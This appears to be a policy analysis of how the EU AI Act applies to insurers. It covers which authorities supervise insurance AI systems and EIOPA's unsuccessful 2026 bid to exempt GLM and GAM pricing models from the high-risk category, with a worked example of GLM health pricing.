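One of the legislators' several exceptions for the first group covers systems provided by financial institutions, to the extent that those systems fall under Article 74(6). This exception very likely covers insurers. Article 75 does not name them, but recital 158 of the AI Act includes the authorities under Solvency II and the IDD among the financial supervisors. If an insurance group trained its own general-purpose model and built a life underwriting system on it, the national supervisor would remain responsible.

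Few insurers will need this exception, because they mostly buy AI products or build on other companies' models. If an insurer builds an underwriting system on another company's model, the system and the model have different providers, so the AI Office normally has no exclusive competence.

The exception does not apply when an insurer only uses a finished system. If a large AI company sold insurers an underwriting system built on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the AI company, and the national authority would supervise the insurer as deployer. If the national authority suspected that the AI company had broken the rules, it could send the AI Office a reasoned request through the national contact point. The AI Office would then have up to four months to say whether it intended to act.

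The exception for financial institutions does not cover AI systems integrated into very large online platforms, which leaves another gap. As Article 75 is worded, the AI Office could be responsible for an insurer's life quotation tool if it were integrated into such a platform.

For a life insurer in Germany, the rules work out roughly as follows.

| AI system | Who checks the provider | Who checks the insurer as user |
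|---|---|---|
| Life pricing model built by the insurer | BaFin | BaFin |
| Life pricing model bought from a specialist software company | Probably BaFin, since the German law also assigns it systems that insurers use | BaFin |
| Underwriting system that an AI company built on its own general-purpose model | AI Office | BaFin |
| Customer chatbot that the insurer built on another company's model | BaFin | BaFin |
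| Recruitment system bought from a specialist software company | Bundesnetzagentur | Bundesnetzagentur |

### EIOPA's requests for a role

EIOPA cannot enforce the AI Act, so it has tried to influence how others interpret it. Hielkema has asked for EIOPA to have a greater role on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities.

The legislators did not give EIOPA a seat on the European Artificial Intelligence Board. Under Article 65 of the AI Act, each member state has one representative on the Board, and the European Data Protection Supervisor takes part as an observer. The Board may invite other EU bodies, including EIOPA, case by case when a discussion concerns them.

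EIOPA took a different approach in its *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* (2026), published on 14 April, which proposed a new Article 96(3). Article 96 governs the Commission's guidelines on applying the AI Act. Focus Team Assicurazioni's law firm note *EIOPA* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording, under which EIOPA and its two sister authorities, for banking and for securities markets, "may provide input" to guidelines on how the AI Act applies to banks, investment firms and insurers. EIOPA argued that continuous involvement would reduce duplication and help guidelines take proper account of insurers' existing governance.

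This was a modest request, since the Commission would not have had to follow the advice and can already ask for it. The European actuaries' association said in a press release that the aim was to "formally enable" the authorities to contribute (AAE, 2026). A formal right would have mattered mainly if the Commission did not want to hear from them.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU did not adopt the proposal. The final Digital Omnibus amends Article 96(1) but adds no third paragraph. The Commission must involve the AI Board when it issues guidelines and pay particular attention to the sectors most likely to be affected. National governments therefore have a formal role in preparing the guidelines through the Board, but EIOPA has no seat on it. EIOPA's timing probably did not help, because Parliament and Council reached their provisional agreement on 7 May, just over three weeks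 after EIOPA published the letter.

National insurance supervisors have a somewhat stronger position in their own countries. If a national AI authority plans guidance on AI in an area that other EU law covers, Article 70(8) requires it to consult the authority responsible for that law, as appropriate. EIOPA can work through the national supervisors, who sit on its governing board. Where a supervisor is also the market surveillance authority, as in Germany and Ireland, EIOPA can share its view of insurance law with the people who enforce the AI Act without needing a new legal right.

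### The case for financial supervisors, and the doubts

The main argument for putting financial supervisors in charge is that they know the business. In the postcode example, somebody has to judge whether postcode adds real information about mortality or mostly stands in for ethnic origin. That takes actuarial skill, which a general AI authority would have to hire or borrow. Financial supervisors already know the insurer's governance and its IT controls under DORA.

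The second argument is that a firm should have one contact. The German cooperative banks' association (BVR) made this argument in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*. It objected to dividing supervision of one firm's AI between BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur, and wanted BaFin to be responsible regardless of a system's risk category. The same reasoning would apply to insurers. Germany still kept the division, which makes sense for recruitment systems, because BaFin has no special knowledge of hiring and the Bundesnetzagentur can compare such systems across industries.

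A more serious concern is that authorities may not have enough qualified staff. Article 70 requires them to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. BaFin plans to review a sample, which is normal for market surveillance, but how much it finds will depend on how many people can test a model properly. Under the German plans, BaFin could also bring in third parties and recover the cost. The German occupational pensions association, aba, criticised the planned cost-recovery rule in its lobbying register entry *Prüfzuständigkeite für Verstöße gegen die KI-Verordnung vorrangig bei Aufsichtsbehörden ansiedeln* (2026).

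The other doubt concerns fundamental rights. Retail Banker International, citing Reuters, reports that BaFin's president, Mark Branson, has promised fair access to financial services and no discrimination by AI. But a supervisor that usually checks whether premiums match risk may be slow to object when a premium does so but still disadvantages a protected group.

Article 77 of the AI Act, which the legislators revised in 2026, partly addresses this. National bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request a system's AI Act documentation from the market surveillance authority. If necessary, that authority must get it from the insurer without undue delay, and the two bodies must assist each other. In Germany, the central complaints desk must also forward complaints within such a body's remit.

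These provisions make a financial supervisor a reasonable choice for overseeing life and health pricing, and probably a better one than a general AI authority without actuaries. The equality body still depends on that supervisor, however. It can obtain the file on a pricing model and use any powers it has under national law, but only the market surveillance authority can order the insurer to correct the model under the AI Act.

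## EIOPA's 2026 request to exempt traditional pricing models

Many life and health insurance pricing models are statistical formulas that insurers have used for decades. In April 2026 Hielkema asked the EU institutions to remove these formulas from the AI Act's high-risk category, provided that people supervise them. A market surveillance authority can order an insurer to correct a life or health pricing model only if the Act covers that model.

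### How a GLM prices a health policy

A generalised linear model (GLM) predicts an outcome, such as a customer's yearly medical costs, from factors that an actuary has chosen. A computer uses past claims to estimate one number, a coefficient, for each factor. In insurance pricing, the formula usually predicts the logarithm of the cost, so each factor multiplies the predicted cost by a fixed amount.

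Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer expects a 40-year-old non-smoker to cost €400 a year. The coefficient for smoking is 0.5, and the coefficient for each year of age above 40 is 0.03:

expected cost = €400 × e^(0.5 × smoker + 0.03 × years above 40)

"Smoker" is 1 for a smoker and 0 for anyone else. For a 50-year-old smoker the exponent is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the expected cost is €400 × e^0.8, or about €890. The insurer then adds its expenses and a profit margin.

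Anyone who has the formula can break this figure into its parts. Smoking multiplies the cost by e^0.5, about 1.65, and ten extra years multiply it by e^0.3, about 1.35. A 50-year-old non-smoker would cost €540. An actuary who doubts that smoking adds 65% has only one number to check against medical evidence.

The drawback is that each extra year of age adds the same 3% at 30 as at 70. The German Association of Actuaries' *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026) contains an invented motor insurance GLM in which claims become about 2.5% less frequent with each year of the driver's age. Taken literally, the model predicts less frequent claims from 90-year-olds than from any younger drivers.

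A generalised additive model (GAM) removes this limit by replacing the age coefficient with a curve that the computer fits to the data. In motor insurance, the curve could fall until late middle age and then rise. The model still adds the factors' contributions together, as a GLM does, so an actuary can plot the curve and see what age contributes to any price.

A boosted-tree model, a common machine-learning method, combines hundreds or thousands of small decision trees. Each tree sorts customers by simple questions, such as whether they are over 52 and whether they smoke, and corrects part of the error left by the earlier trees. The effect of smoking can then depend on age, weight and district at once, so no single number or curve represents it. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, describes the shape of such an effect as "buried inside 3,000 trees". Analysts need additional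 tools to estimate it.

### The letter of 13 April 2026

Hielkema addressed her letter to the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the European Commission. According to the Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE supports EIOPA’s call* (2026), EIOPA's Board of Supervisors had agreed to the letter on 24 March, so national supervisors backed it too. The letter proposed two amendments to the Digital Omnibus on AI. One concerned EIOPA's input to guidelines, and the other would have rewritten point 5(c) of Annex III.

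The new wording, which Focus Team Assicurazioni reproduces, would keep life and health pricing on the high-risk list but exempt AI systems "relying solely on" GLMs and GAMs "under human supervision". It would name linear and logistic regression as types of GLM. Linear regression predicts an amount, while logistic regression predicts a probability, such as the chance that a customer dies within a year.

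EIOPA argued that these models are inherently transparent, that insurers use them widely and that they do not pose the risks that the AI Act's stricter governance is meant to address. It also thought treating them like newer and more complex methods would defeat the Omnibus's aim of simplification. It added that GLMs are not autonomous and have been in use since the 1980s, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026).

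One problem with EIOPA's proposed wording was the word "solely". An insurer might use machine learning to sort occupations into risk groups and then use those groups in a GLM. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) asked the Commission to confirm that one such upstream step, such as clustering claims data, does not make the whole process high-risk. Under EIOPA's wording it probably would, because the Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system.

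"Human supervision" is also vague. It covers both an actuary who approves the model once a year and an underwriter who reviews every application, but only the underwriter is likely to notice a wrong result for a particular person.

The category of GAMs is also wider than the word "traditional" suggests. Maillart and Robert explain in *Distill knowledge of additive tree models into generalized linear models* that GAMs originally used smooth curves, but some newer ones use boosted trees to produce the curve for each factor. They also propose a way to transfer what additive tree models have learned into a GLM. An insurer could therefore use machine learning to find the pricing structure and then run only the resulting GLM, which the exemption would seem to cover. This is no great problem if the reason for the exemption is that people can read the model, but if the reason is the long track record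 of GLMs, the exemption would cover models that do not have one.

### The Omnibus and the letter of 10 July

The European Parliament and Council of the EU did not adopt the exemption. In the final Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, they amended Annexes I and VIII and added an Annex XIV, but did not change Annex III. In Article 3, they changed the definition of a "safety component" but not that of an AI system.

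Two days later, EIOPA sent its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026) to the Commission alone, again seeking an exclusion from the high-risk classification. With the Omnibus finished, the obvious remaining opportunity was the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems. The consultation on the draft guidelines was originally due to close on 23 June, according to Lehtmets (2026) in *The Commission just told insurers how high-risk AI will be classified*, but the Commission extended it by a month, so EIOPA's letter arrived in time.

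The Commission can do less through guidelines than the legislators could have done through the Omnibus, because guidelines only interpret the law. The Commission acknowledges in its draft that changing the list of high-risk uses takes a delegated act, a legal measure that Parliament or Council can block and that must meet the strict conditions of Article 7. The Commission could say in the guidelines that certain GLMs are not AI systems, but it could not easily exempt a model that it accepts is an AI system and that an insurer uses to price health cover.

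There is no sign yet of a decision. The final guidelines do not appear to have been issued. As of July, the latest item in EIOPA's published correspondence was its own letter.

### Not AI, or AI but not high-risk

GLMs need no exemption if they are not AI systems. EIOPA (2022) took this approach during the original negotiations, naming the capacity to learn with little or no human intervention as a mark of AI. According to Focus Team Assicurazioni, EIOPA still preferred in April 2026 to exclude GLMs from the definition of AI systems, but wanted them at least removed from the high-risk category. Its amendment would have done only the second, and its phrase "AI systems relying solely on" GLMs implies that some GLMs are AI systems.

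The AI Act's definition of an AI system depends on whether the system infers how to generate its outputs, and under recital 12 this inference has to go beyond "basic data processing". In its February 2025 guidelines on the definition, the Commission names linear and logistic regression as methods that may fall outside it even though they involve some inference, according to the German Association of Actuaries. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) notes that EIOPA cites this exclusion in its August 2025 Opinion. While consulting on the draft Opinion, EIOPA wrote that the Commission's guidance might make the AI Act's impact on insurance "more proportionate and targeted than originally anticipated".

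Actuaries disagree about how broadly this guidance applies. The Actuarial Association of Europe says GLMs fall outside the core definition. The German association still sees some uncertainty, because the guidelines are not binding, call for case-by-case assessment and give only the two kinds of regression as examples. It wants the Commission to state explicitly that GLMs and GAMs are not AI.

The German association checks GLMs and GAMs against seven elements of the definition and concludes that they lack autonomy, adaptiveness and inference. The point about adaptiveness is weak because the definition does not require adaptiveness.

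On autonomy, the association concedes that insurers run these models unattended, but says that experts have specified the equation and that the system makes no decision outside it. Much the same is true of a boosted-tree model that an insurer trains once and then freezes, which gives the same customer the same price until somebody retrains it. The clearest difference is that people can read a GLM, but the definition does not mention readability.

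The argument about inference is better. In a GLM, a person chooses the factors and the form of the equation, and the data determine only the coefficients. Fitting one could plausibly count as basic data processing. That description is harder to apply to a GAM, because the data also determine the shape of each curve.

The table shows how the two solutions would differ in their effects on a new GLM for health insurance pricing once the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

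| Rule | High-risk AI | AI, but not high-risk | Not AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment, registration, fundamental rights impact assessment | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act duty to check the data for discriminatory bias | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for bias checks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | Yes | No | No |
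| The AI Act's bans and its duty to support staff's AI literacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| EIOPA's Opinion on AI governance | No | Yes | No |
| Solvency II, the IDD, data protection and equality law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Article 4a, which the legislators added in the Omnibus, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data if they cannot detect and correct bias otherwise. Providers and deployers of other AI systems may do the same under similar conditions, though Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. If a GLM is not AI, Article 4a very likely does not apply, and the insurer needs another legal basis to use the data. Taking GLMs out of the definition of AI would give insurers the most relief, but it would therefore also make it harder for them to test their prices for ethnic bias.

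As a side effect, EIOPA's amendment would have brought the exempted models under the Opinion. For those models, insurers would have faced EIOPA's non-binding expectations, including reasonable efforts to remove bias, instead of the AI Act's binding duties.

### The case for the exemption

The best argument for the exemption EIOPA requested is that it would reward insurers for using models people can check. EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) identifies limited explainability in particular as a source of AI's risks, because it can increase bias. A supervisor can check a generalised linear model (GLM) coefficient by coefficient. The German actuaries warn that if a GLM carries the same obligations as a neural network, insurers have less reason to choose the GLM.

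The actuaries' associations also say that supervisors have limited time and should spend it on systems that are hard to understand. They point out that Solvency II, the IDD and professional standards already govern how insurers build, validate and update GLMs.

Support extends beyond the actuaries. According to the German actuarial association, the German Insurance Association (GDV) also wants the definition clarified, and the European Central Bank made a similar argument for financial services in its opinion on the Omnibus. BaFin, which will have to enforce the high-risk duties against German insurers, wants a narrower and more pragmatic definition of AI. Actuaries have a professional interest in the outcome because they build and sign off these models, though the European actuarial association says its advice is independent of the industry.

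The argument that GLMs have been used for decades is weaker. Long use shows that they predict claims well, but it is poor evidence that they treat people fairly. For decades, European insurers used readable models to charge men and women different premiums, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled in its 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment that they had to stop by December 2012.

### Proxies in a readable model

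A readable model can also discriminate without using a forbidden factor. If the insurer adds a coefficient of 0.2 for living in a certain district, everybody there pays 22% more. For the 50-year-old smoker, the exponent rises to 1.0 and the expected cost rises from €890 to about €1,087.

An auditor can see the 0.2 at once, but cannot tell from it whether the district is a proxy for ethnic origin, like the postcode in the earlier life insurance example. To find out, the insurer has to compare prices across ethnic groups, and the formula contains no information about those groups. The German actuaries' motor example has a similar factor, a regional class in which each step up adds about 20% to the expected number of claims.

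The German association replies that actuaries' long training ensures non-discriminatory use. Good actuaries may well catch the problem, but that depends on the actuary, not the type of model. A wrong refusal of cover also does the applicant as much damage if it comes from a GLM as if it comes from a neural network.

The exemption is also hard to justify for the right to an explanation under Article 86. An insurer can explain a GLM's result more easily than that of almost any other model, so it could meet this duty at little cost. The exemption would have removed the duty along with the more expensive ones. In April, EIOPA did not propose a narrower exemption that dropped conformity assessment and registration but kept the bias check and the right to an explanation, though this would have addressed much of the complaint about cost.

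### Purpose and human supervision

The AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and EIOPA's exemption would also have changed that. In paragraph 70 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to classify them differently.

Paragraph 70 makes it difficult for the Commission to grant the exemption through guidelines, particularly an exemption that depends on human supervision. It does not refute Hielkema's proposal, because the Commission was interpreting the existing law and she wanted to change it. It also does not settle whether a GLM is AI, since the Commission's test applies only to AI systems.

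The legislators did let technique affect some of the duties. If a provider develops a high-risk system without training a model on data, the system is still high-risk, but the Act's data rules apply only to the testing data.

The European actuaries want a different approach and have asked the Commission, among other requests, to base the classification on autonomy and human oversight (Hadjistyllis, 2026, *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*). They also want to exclude mortality tables, which give the probability of death at each age, and Cox models, which estimate how factors such as smoking change the rate of deaths over time.

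They also want an actuary's sign-off under Solvency II to count as meaningful human oversight. Counting it would help even if GLMs stay high-risk, because insurers could rely on a check they already carry out. But the sign-off alone would not be enough. The AI Act requires that people can override a system in use, and approving a model in January doesn't enable an actuary to correct its decision on an application in June.

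One of the Commission's examples suggests that the Commission will resist a broad exclusion. In the example, an AI system reviews life insurance applications using data such as the applicant's age, health, family history and occupation, and relies on mortality tables to estimate the probability of death. The Commission counts this system as high-risk if its output guides whether the insurer accepts the application and on what terms. The example assumes that the system is already AI, so it does not imply that a mortality table is an AI system by itself. But an insurer could not avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that the system uses a traditional table.
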